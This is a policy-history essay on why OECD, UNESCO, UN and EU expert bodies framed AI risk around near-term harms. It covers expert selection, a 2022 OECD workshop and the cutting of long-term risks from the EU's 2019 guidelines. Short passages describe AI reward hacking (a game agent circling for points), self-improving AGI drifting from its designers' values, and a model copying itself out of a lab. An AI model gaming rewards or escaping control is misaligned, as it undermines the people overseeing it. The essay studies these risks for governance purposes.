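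The US government, whose country hosts the most AI laboratories, has used its position to oppose international control, not to promote it through warnings of extinction. This also counts against the idea that warnings of catastrophe simply serve the countries with the laboratories. The US position makes sense, because if governments accepted that frontier models might kill millions of people, the obvious places to inspect would be in California. In 2023, Guterres welcomed proposals for a UN body inspired partly by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body would demand most from the countries with the leading laboratories.

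Much of the disagreement is therefore about remedies. Limits on chip sales mainly burden countries that are trying to catch up, while inspections and mandatory testing fall mainly on the leaders. A government in Africa or South-East Asia could accept that the danger is real, support inspections and still oppose chip controls. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which would help reduce their dependence on foreign assessments of risk but would not give them more computing power.

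## How the organizations chose their experts

Experts scoped the OECD's 2019 principles and drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation before governments negotiated either text. A risk the experts left out would be included only if a government added it, and few governments were interested. The choice of experts may therefore explain the focus on near-term harms. The OECD's records allow a partial test, because the organization consulted two very different groups about AI, one from 2018 to 2019 and one in 2022.

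### Routes to a seat

When governments nominate experts, the ministry responsible for the subject usually picks them. These experts know what their government can accept, which makes the eventual text easier to adopt. But a ministry has little reason to send someone whose main concern is outside its own work.

Some organizations also reserve seats for outside interests. The OECD gives these seats to advisory bodies for business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. This arrangement suits groups that already have members and an office.

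Staff can invite experts directly, which lets them act quickly and bring in specialists whom no ministry would send, but they tend to invite people they have already heard of.

Anyone can apply to an open call, so the people who review the applications decide who is chosen. If they have to balance regions, genders and disciplines, a small field such as loss-of-control research will probably get only a few seats.

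### The OECD's 55 members

The OECD's list of participants in AIGO names 55 members and thanks 17 other contributors. Governments and the European Commission sent 33 of the members. By employer, the 33 divide as follows:

- 21 worked for bodies that dealt with the economy, industry, digital policy or telecommunications, such as the Danish Business Authority and Mexico's telecommunications regulator.
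- Eight came from universities, research institutes and science funders.
- Two worked for the Commission, one for Germany's labour ministry and one for Hungary's delegation to the OECD.

This classification involves some judgement. The 21 include staff of the British and Emirati AI offices and an American diplomat who worked on communications policy. But nobody came from a defence, interior or health ministry.

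The Committee on Digital Economy Policy had asked for AIGO, and the committee's chair, the Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the group. The experts were therefore less separate from governments than the term "expert group" suggests. Many held the kind of post that deals with the committee, so its delegates were unlikely to notice a danger the experts had missed.

Business held four of the nine reserved seats, civil society and the unions two each, and the technical community one. IBM and Microsoft each had someone in the business seats, and Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, held one of the civil society seats. Industry had a larger share of the EU expert group, with 23 of the final 50 members, according to Breton (2022).

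The OECD invited the remaining 13. Five worked at universities or public research institutes, including two at Harvard and two at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The OECD also invited Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics and society unit. Both companies were trying to build AGI, so the absence of leading laboratories cannot explain why the principles did not mention catastrophe. But Clark and Harding held only two of the 55 seats, and the membership list does not show what anyone said in the meetings.

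No member came from an institute that worked mainly on extreme risks. Researchers at such institutes were not hard to find, since UNICRI had invited Bostrom to speak in 2015 and one of his colleagues in 2017.

The government delegates came from 23 countries. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part although they were not OECD members. No delegates came from Africa, China or India, and Mexico sent the only delegation from Latin America. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links this kind of imbalance to older membership rules that let countries with advanced economies lead the early work at the OECD and the G7. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) names only four OECD members from the "Global Majority", a term for the regions where most of the world's people live. Two of them, Colombia and Costa Rica, joined after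 the OECD had adopted its principles.

### The closed workshop of October 2022

On 20 October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the OECD's AI Unit and Strategic Foresight Unit held a closed workshop on future risks from AI. It was part of an OECD-wide initiative called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The OECD's summary therefore gives the group's views without attributing them to individuals.

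Nine OECD staff and eleven outside experts took part. Four of the outside experts worked for AI laboratories: Clark, who had since co-founded Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Five came from organizations concerned with extreme or long-term risks, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. One of the five was Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on the confused use of "near-term" and "long-term". The remaining two experts were Helen Toner, from a think tank on security and technology, and Conrad Tucker, an engineering professor.

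| | AIGO, 2018–2019 | Workshop, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from outside the OECD's staff | 55 | 11 |
| Sent by governments or the European Commission | 33 | 0 |
| In seats for business, unions, civil society or the technical community | 9 | 0 |
| Invited individually | 13 | 11 |
| Employed by OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| From organizations focused on extreme or long-term risks | 0 | 5 |

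The workshop's participants agreed that future AI could produce "critical risks, including potential existential risks", and that governments should pay attention to them. They thought both specialised and more general systems could be dangerous. They expected many of the risks to grow as AI became more capable and more widely used, so they wanted governments to act before that happened.

The experts were concerned partly because developers had no robust way to ensure that a system's outputs matched its user's goals or broader human values. They mentioned reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a badly specified measure of success without doing what its developers wanted. They regarded such failures in existing systems as small versions of the problems that AGI safety researchers had described. They also expected that large models trained by reinforcement learning (a method that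 rewards desired actions) would mark an important step towards AGI when they began to act directly on the world, for example through the internet.

Many of the workshop's other examples would have fitted easily into the 2019 principles. The experts discussed manipulation, profiling, excessive trust in flawed systems and job losses, and thought programmers might be easier to replace than low-wage workers. They also discussed cyberweapons and unreliable AI in chemical or nuclear plants. The experts were invited for their interest in extreme risks but also discussed near-term ones, which suggests that AIGO could have added catastrophe to its list without dropping bias or privacy.

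The participants were less certain about the size of the danger, and admitted in their closing points that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are". They advised the OECD to start discussing long-term and extreme risks with governments while continuing to address medium-term ones. They also recommended that the OECD and others seek more funding for monitoring AI risks. Experts often recommend more work on their own subject, but this group also warned that a few companies could gain too much power, which did not obviously serve the interests of the four participants who worked for leading laboratories.

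OECD staff acknowledged that the list was narrow. In a note beneath it, they described the event as an initial scoping discussion with experts focused on long-term risks and promised "broader input" in future workshops. All ten outside organizations were British or American. The participants' agreement is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believed, because the staff had mostly invited people who already took extreme risks seriously.

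A privacy campaigner could fairly complain that the 2022 workshop left out people who study existing harms. A researcher on extreme risks could complain that AIGO left out people who study those risks, and an official from Kenya could object to both lists.

### UNESCO's drafting group

UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020 and balanced the group by region. Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* described them as specialists in the ethics of AI. Their chair, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, was a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, according to IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*. Ethicists were an obvious choice because member states had asked in November 2019 for a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

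UNESCO staff gave the group a long brief, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020). The staff proposed three foundational values: human rights, leaving no one behind and protection of the environment. They also supplied a provisional outline and tables of possible principles and policy actions, and reminded the group to consider UNESCO's own fields, such as education and culture.

At least one phrase from the brief reached the final text. UNESCO staff called the environment "the existential necessity for the humanity", and the recommendation that 193 governments adopted in 2021 uses "existential necessity" for ecosystems. Staff could thus influence the wording even though they had no vote.

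The brief made these suggestions but let the experts decide the draft's content and structure, and one of its options for defining AI covered "current and possible future applications". An expert who wanted a paragraph on loss of control could have proposed one. But the group, which met online because of the pandemic, produced its first version in six weeks and had little time to go far beyond the suggested outline.

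The experts revised their draft after public consultations, and 48 member states commented on it. In April and June 2021, governments sent their own technical and legal experts to negotiate the text. About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021).

By then it was hard to add a large new subject. Delegates had agreed to discuss only substantive amendments that were important to their countries and did not repeat earlier debates. Even so, they had to work through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs between the two sessions. The chair refused to consider late proposals, including an Iranian one to cite a 2005 UN agreement on the information society.

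Delegates argued about the grounds of discrimination, gender diversity, protection for whistle-blowers and whether teaching materials should be in minority languages. They also disagreed about a more distant possibility, legal personality for AI systems. Most wanted the text to rule it out, but Japan asked them not to close the discussion because the question might matter in future. The disputed paragraph was meant to protect human oversight, but the disagreement was about who would be legally responsible for an AI system rather than whether people could stop one.

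### Open calls at the United Nations

The UN chose its High-level Advisory Body on AI partly through an open call. The UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* invited nominations until 31 August 2023 and let people nominate themselves. The call attracted more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to a slide presentation on the body's *Governing AI for Humanity*. Secretary-General Guterres also considered nominations from governments. He appointed 38 members, and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, joined them as secretary.

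Guterres had to balance the advisory body by region, gender, age and expertise. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists a Franciscan friar, a Pakistani digital rights campaigner and an adviser to Kenya's government. Several members came from large technology companies. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Natasha Crampton was in charge of Microsoft's policy on responsible AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, became one of the two co-chairs.

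A few people concerned about extreme risks also had seats. They included Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council about human extinction three months earlier. Yet the members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that they had focused on "the near-term opportunities and risks, based on science". They described the text as a majority consensus and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

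A survey that UN staff ran for the advisory body in May 2024 gives some evidence against one possible explanation, that a geographically balanced group is less interested in dangers from advanced AI. The staff invited experts from their own and the body's networks, then used referrals to reach under-represented regions. The 348 respondents, from 68 countries, rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm on a scale from 1 to 5. For unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, excluding weapons, the average was 2.95 among people from Western countries and 3.28 among everyone else.

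Both groups placed this danger near the bottom of their lists, below discrimination and false information. The respondents were not a random sample of experts, and the question covered only the next 18 months, so they may have worried more about later systems. Still, the non-Western respondents were slightly more concerned about systems acting on their own than the Western ones.

### Choosing the UN Scientific Panel

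Governments negotiated the rules for the UN Scientific Panel in detail. Under a June 2025 draft (UN, 2025), the Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and other sources, and no more than two members could share a nationality. A 17 July draft (UN, 2025) omitted the mention of governments' nominations and the nationality limit. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution governments adopted in August, restored both.

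Most companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, but those two countries can have at most four of the 40 members between them. The resolution also limits each employer to two members, excludes UN staff and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes the members, and the General Assembly appoints them.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's panel on artificial intelligence. According to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The General Assembly then approved the list by 117 votes to 2, for terms that began on 12 February 2026. The Inquirer reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while America's allies voted in favour,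 as did Russia and China.

The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's record of the meeting. Ukraine abstained because it saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to a large state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to treat helping countries develop their AI skills and resources as a core issue, and Britain asked the new members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

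Most of the 40 people listed in the UN's *Panel Members* are academics. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each employ one of them, but none is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic. The panel is therefore more independent of those two companies but has less direct knowledge of their unreleased models. Eight members are from African countries, a clear change from AIGO. Four of them hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, so balancing nationalities does not ensure the same balance in where members work.

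### The same people on several lists

The organizations sometimes chose the same people. Yi Zeng served on UNESCO's drafting group, a World Health Organization group on AI in health and the UN advisory body, according to UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*. Ruttkamp-Bloem joined the advisory body after chairing UNESCO's group. Gill had also been one of the UNESCO group's 24 members, according to India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel*. As the UN's technology envoy, he was secretary of the advisory body, which recommended a scientific panel. The UN's digital office later helped review the panel's candidates.

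Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including the OECD and the UN, nominated people to the advisory panel for the report's 2026 edition. The nominees gave technical feedback on the report.

Overlapping membership saves time, because an experienced member knows what governments have already agreed. It also means that apparently separate bodies may be getting advice from some of the same people.

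### Did new experts change the agenda?

The dates suggest that organizations became interested in a subject first and then looked for people who knew about it, rather than that new experts put catastrophic risk on the agenda. The OECD's committee decided in May 2018 to seek principles that would encourage trust and adoption, and AIGO first met that September. UNESCO's members chose ethics as their subject four months before Azoulay appointed the experts. The OECD already had an initiative on existential risks when its staff invited eleven outsiders to discuss AI in 2022. Guterres told the Security Council about existential risks from AI in July 2023, before he had chosen his advisory body.

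This order is partly unavoidable, since an organization usually needs a subject before it can look for specialists. It also does not show where the OECD's interest in existential risk came from. The workshop summary gives no start date for the initiative, and earlier advisers may have helped persuade staff to create it.

Clark's two appearances at the OECD give better evidence. He took part in both the 2018–2019 group and the 2022 workshop, but the resulting texts differed greatly. In 2018 the OECD wanted principles that governments would adopt, and governments or the European Commission had sent most of the other members. In 2022 its staff asked about future dangers, most of the other outside participants studied such dangers, and no government had to approve the summary. AI had also advanced considerably by then, and Clark's own views may have changed. The comparison therefore cannot isolate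 the effect of the other experts, but it suggests that including someone from a leading laboratory was not enough to make a text focus on future dangers.

Zeng's record suggests the same about individual advocates. He served on UNESCO's drafting group, whose work led to a text that does not mention human extinction, and on the UN advisory body, which focused on near-term risks. He may have raised extinction and failed to persuade his colleagues, or he may have thought it unsuitable for those texts.

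Experts can still change an agenda once they are in place. The 2022 workshop advised the OECD to raise extreme risks with governments, and the organization later created its expert group on AI futures. At the UN, the General Assembly asked the Scientific Panel to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without singling out catastrophe, and let the members elect their own co-chairs. When the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Bengio, one of the co-chairs, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to the UN (2026). The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks to "our species" were too high. She is best known for her work on press freedom and disinformation, so by then such warnings were also coming from outside the field of AI safety.

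If the OECD had invited five more people from organizations focused on extreme risks in 2018, they would have held five of 60 seats. The group's remit would still have been to encourage AI adoption, and governments would still have had to approve the text. The five might have gotten a sentence about severe or irreversible harm added, since the principles already covered unreasonable safety risks, but it would have been much harder to make such harm one of the main subjects.

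## The deletion of long-term risks from the EU's 2019 guidelines

In December 2018, experts appointed by the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines with a section on long-term risks from AI. They cut most of that section from the final version, published in April 2019. Because both versions are public and several participants have described the argument over the section, this is the period's best-documented case of experts proposing such risks for an official AI text and then cutting them.

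The European Union differs from most international organizations in that it can pass laws that bind its members, and its executive, the Commission, proposes them. The experts weren't negotiating for governments, so the case provides little evidence of what states would have accepted, but much better evidence of how invited specialists decide what to present to them. The OECD's principles also began with invited specialists making such decisions.

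### Fifty-two members

The Commission set up the EU expert group in June 2018 and asked it for two reports, one containing ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI and the other recommending policies and investments. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives an inside account. Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, so she knew the process well but had some reason to defend it. The members had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to finish them. They met nine times in person, and some of them complained about the pace.

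The Commission wanted academics and civil society in the group, and also industry, because it would be up to companies whether to apply the guidelines. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobby associations brought the industry total to 26, exactly half the group. They counted only four experts in ethics and ten organizations that worked on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organization, told them that industry dominated the group. The software company SAP, for example, had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobby association that also had a seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was on SAP's supervisory board.

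A member's employer is an imperfect guide to their opinions, though. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, represented his investment company in the EU group, so anyone counting members by employer would probably put him with industry.

The group worked by consensus and could vote only if it could not reach one. Any member could also refuse to sign and instead write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did.

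### Section 5.5 of the draft

*Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 2018) listed five "critical concerns" in its first chapter. Four were about technology that already existed or was in development: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, scoring citizens' behaviour, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, in section 5.5, was "Potential longer-term concerns".

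The experts began that section by acknowledging that all existing AI worked only in particular domains and needed people to specify its targets. They described the long-term concerns as speculative by nature. The probability might be very low, they wrote, but the harm could in some cases be very high. They gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. Such systems might suffer in large numbers, and some might need rights.
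- Artificial moral agents, meaning systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them. They could make it harder to hold people responsible and could threaten human self-determination.
- AGI that improves itself without supervision by developing more powerful successors. Even if its designers had carefully given it human values, nobody could be sure that later generations would keep them.

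Only the third example is close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control, and none of the three footnotes mentions human extinction. The first example is partly about harm to machines. The experts made the section easier to attack by grouping the three examples, because a colleague who found machine suffering far-fetched could dismiss self-improving AI along with it.

The case for including long-term risks rested on a calculation used in risk assessment, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people has an expected toll of a thousand deaths, which would justify considerable spending on prevention. But the experts also cited "black swans", events so rare that nobody may have observed one, and noted that science cannot compute their probability, so the calculation cannot be applied to them. The experts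 accordingly asked only for investment in reducing the uncertainty about long-term risks and for research on self-improving AGI to follow safety conditions, not for a ban or a delay.

The experts noted at the top of section 5.5 that the section had been "highly controversial" and that they had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. They put a milder notice above the whole list of critical concerns, so they had not agreed on the near-term ones either.

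### More than 500 comments

The draft was open for public comment until 1 February 2019 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Smuha calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of a topic on which comments contradicted one another, and says the experts were similarly divided. Some commenters also found the draft's tone too negative, while others found it too optimistic.

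The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation, was firmly in the first camp. In *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Center for Data Innovation, 2019), it asked the experts to separate speculative concerns from proven ones and not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". This reasoning would count against section 5.5, but the think tank applied it mainly to near-term harms, objecting, for instance, to the experts' statements that AI undermines democratic processes and worsens discrimination.

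Researchers who study extreme risks also commented, though not always about AGI. The Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded submitted *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (CSER, 2019). The response's summary recommends practical measures, such as learning from the cybersecurity community and trying different degrees of openness in research.

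Officials from EU governments also gave the experts feedback at a meeting on 22 January. Smuha does not attribute any of the argument about AGI to these officials.

### What was left in April 2019

The experts presented the final text on 8 April, and the Commission published it as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019). It still had a passage headed "Potential longer-term concerns", but the passage was much weaker.

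| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Numbered section in the first chapter | Short paragraph among the examples at the end |
| Examples | Three in the main text, each explained in a footnote | Five in a single footnote, none explained |
| View of the risk | Perhaps very unlikely, but possibly very harmful | Uncertain, but with a high potential impact |
| Proposed response | Invest in reducing the uncertainty | Assess the topics regularly |

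The remaining footnote names AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale). It attributes the concern to "some" and adds that many others consider these possibilities unrealistic.

Klöver and Fanta overstated the change when they reported that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from a hint in a footnote. Their quotation of the footnote differs from the published English, probably because their article first appeared in German and a translator put the quotation back into English. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, the member who had argued most publicly for the section, also overstated the change. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks".

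The experts weakened the discussion of long-term risks more than they deleted it, but the loss was still substantial. They removed the explanation of how a self-improving system might drift away from its designers' values. A developer who read the final text would learn that some people worried about AGI, but not why.

Smuha writes that most members accepted that long-term risks in general deserved assessment, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. They argued about it "until the last hour of the last meeting". The final text fits her account, keeping the general point in the main paragraph and moving the disputed examples into the footnote.

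### The red lines

The experts had a separate argument about red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Metzinger faced different opponents in the two disputes, but people often merge them because he was on the losing side of both.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been responsible for defining the red lines. After several workshops, their candidates included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

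According to Metzinger, many industry representatives then pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the entire document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl as one of them. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DigitalEurope, a lobby association whose 65 large corporate members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft. She declined to comment to the journalists. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the EU guidelines were published, she praised them as a breakthrough by a very diverse group.

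Two named members blamed industry for this change, and the person they accused did not deny it. The four subjects were already in the December draft under the heading "Critical concerns", so the experts had at least begun to soften the red lines before the public saw any version.

The final guidelines say that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger's complaint that no non-negotiable principles were left is therefore not quite accurate. But developers have to decide for themselves whether an acceptable trade-off exists, and a company selling a citizen-scoring program might well conclude that one does. A prohibition that named citizen scoring would have left the company much less room to reach that conclusion.

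### The objection from academics

The reported opponents of the long-term section were academics. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in particular, had threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in the document. The journalists do not say who told them this and quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. Their main interviewee, Metzinger, may have been the source, in which case the claim comes from someone on the other side of the argument.

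A month later, Floridi published his own assessment of the guidelines, *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He replied to critics who thought the guidelines weak or unoriginal, citing Metzinger's article as an example. He argued that the principles were consistent with the state of the debate on AI ethics and gave Europe a common benchmark, which it needed because more than 70 competing sets of principles were in circulation. He did not mention the long-term section or a threat to leave.

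If Floridi did threaten to withdraw, his likely reasons appear in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, in which he dismissed fears of superintelligent machines as a distraction from the real problems of digital technology. Dignum's reasons are less clear.

Floridi disclosed that Google had funded some of his research on the ethics of automation, and Klöver and Fanta noted that he had recently been willing to join an ethics board at the company. Google was also represented in the expert group. These ties to industry are a reason for caution, but they do not explain why Google would want the section removed, given that it owned DeepMind, which was openly trying to build AGI.

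Two members could not veto the section under the group's rules, since the others could have outvoted them. But the resignation of two prominent academics shortly before the deadline would have been embarrassing, especially when critics already thought the group was too close to business. If the two did threaten to resign, the threat was probably more effective than voting against the section would have been.

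Metzinger could have made the same threat, or at least written a dissent, but he signed. He called the guidelines a compromise of which he was not proud, but also the best in the world on the subject. The day after they were published, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) recalled in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he had helped Metzinger prepare some passages towards the end of the work, and that none of them reached the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his verdict that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed.

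### "Ethics washing"

Metzinger used the episode to accuse companies more broadly of ethics washing, by which he meant organizing debates about ethics to distract the public and to delay or prevent binding rules. He said politicians sometimes did the same. The guidelines were voluntary, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them. Klöver and Fanta added that the group had suspended its work on policy recommendations in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, which gave industry a few more months without new law.

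Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so it made little sense to blame the experts for producing them. She pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a pause on new ones. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same group recommended that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns and consider mandatory checks before the release of AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

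Later events support Smuha's view about delay. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the version adopted in 2024 bans some forms of social scoring, one of Metzinger's original red lines. Metzinger may still have been right about what some companies hoped for in 2019. Either way, a charge about avoiding regulation does not explain why anyone would object to a paragraph on AGI that proposed no regulation.

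### How much of this was industry's doing

Industry had a clear motive to oppose the red lines, because a ban on facial identification or citizen scoring would have lost some companies customers. Section 5.5 would have cost them almost nothing, since Nokia and SAP were not building self-improving AGI and the experts were asking for more research, which companies might even have been paid to do. The most plausible commercial objection is that a gloomy tone would put people off using AI, which the Center for Data Innovation argued about the draft as a whole.

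Smuha also writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Her "often" allows for some industry pressure, and Klöver and Fanta's wording implies that Dignum and Floridi were not the only opponents. Some company representatives may have been content to let the two professors argue for them. But the available testimony does not support the claim that industry removed the long-term risks, and people who make that claim usually rely on evidence from the dispute over red lines.

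The purpose of the guidelines probably also mattered. The Commission wanted something practical, and the experts wrote a checklist that a company could work through before releasing a product. A hospital supplier can check whether its diagnostic software works equally well for men and women, but it cannot do much about the values of a future AGI. Even an expert who worried about AGI might have thought the guidelines were the wrong place to address it.

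If the Commission had appointed nobody from industry, the red lines would have had a much better chance of surviving. Supporters of Section 5.5 would still have faced colleagues who thought its examples unrealistic, and would have had no existing system to point to in reply.

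## What counted as evidence of a risk

Officials wrote about the harms for which they had evidence, which is a simpler explanation for the near-term framing than mandates, vetoes or the choice of experts. In 2019 an official drafting AI principles could cite people whom biased software had harmed, but could support a clause on runaway AI only with arguments about machines that nobody had built. This explains fairly well why near-term harms came first, but less well why the largest dangers were missing altogether, because the same organizations wrote about other harms based on forecasts.

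### What officials could point to by 2021

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

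Surveillance was just as easy to document. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, which reported in 2018 that AI's role in surveillance had "expanded immensely" in the United States, China and many other countries. There had also been deaths. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators determined what its software had detected in the seconds before the crash.

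Nobody could point to a comparable case of catastrophic risk. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, could only play Go. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, wrote fluent paragraphs that often became incoherent. Neither system could have caused a catastrophe on its own.

The available evidence that AI could cause human extinction was indirect. In 2016 OpenAI described a system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game by circling endlessly to hit targets for points, without finishing the race. This was a real example of reward hacking, but it harmed nobody, and connecting it to human extinction requires a long argument.

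Surveys also produced estimates of the risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite one from 2018 in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. An official could have quoted that alarming figure but would have had a harder time defending it, since experts' estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries, according to the OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*.

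Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can be an existential risk factor, meaning that it makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Rivalry over AI, for instance, could discourage safety precautions and raise the chance of war between major powers. On this view, an official could have started from documented surveillance or disinformation and asked what it might lead to. But these pathways are themselves hypotheses, and the paper came out after the OECD and UNESCO had adopted their texts.

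### When a forecast was enough

UN bodies usually assess risks from data they or governments have collected. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University describes several such systems in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. In one, analysts grade food insecurity on a five-level scale, and a high enough grade can trigger intervention. Fournier-Tombs considers technical consensus a precondition for any global commitment on AI harms, and wants assessments to be comparable from year to year.

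These requirements are sensible, but they favour harms that have already happened, because people can count and verify those. Fournier-Tombs also writes that a country with little AI adoption faces little AI risk, which is true of biased hiring software but not of an engineered pathogen.

International organizations also accepted evidence other than past harm. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss the warming climate, and governments had a standing scientific panel on it by 1988. Most of the damage lay ahead, but climate scientists had large datasets and models that others could test against measured temperatures. AI researchers had no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. This helps explain why officials wrote about climate effects decades away but regarded AGI as speculation.

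Evidence less easily explains why international organizations treated job losses as a near-term risk. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. A 2016 OECD working paper used a different method and estimated 9%. The OECD still included the labour market in its principles despite this fivefold difference. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists labour-market effects among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in exposed occupations, and Danish data showing almost no effect.

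Organizations accepted disputed forecasts on some subjects, including jobs. UNESCO's members also had no data when they warned that AI might change humans' sense of themselves in the long term. A shortage of evidence mattered more for subjects without a sponsor, such as human extinction, than for jobs, which had the backing of labour ministries and trade unions.

### The OECD's record of incidents

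The OECD later built an incident monitor to collect evidence of harm from AI. The expert group behind it dates from January 2023, too late to influence the 2019 principles, but the monitor illustrates what policy staff find useful. At the launch, the OECD promised real-time evidence, "especially for real risks", and said that data on past incidents could help prevent similar ones.

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguished harm that has occurred from harm that could occur. The examples below are illustrative and do not come from the OECD.

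| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An AI system directly or indirectly harms health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights | A hiring program rejects qualified women |
| Serious AI incident | The same, with death or other serious harm | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | An AI-assisted attack cuts off a country's electricity for weeks |
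| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | A self-driving car stops just in time |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster | A chatbot gives a tester workable instructions for making a pathogen |

The definitions can cover catastrophic risk. Near misses count as hazards, and a model that copied itself out of a laboratory during a test could count as a serious one. But someone has to decide which harms are plausible, and experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible.

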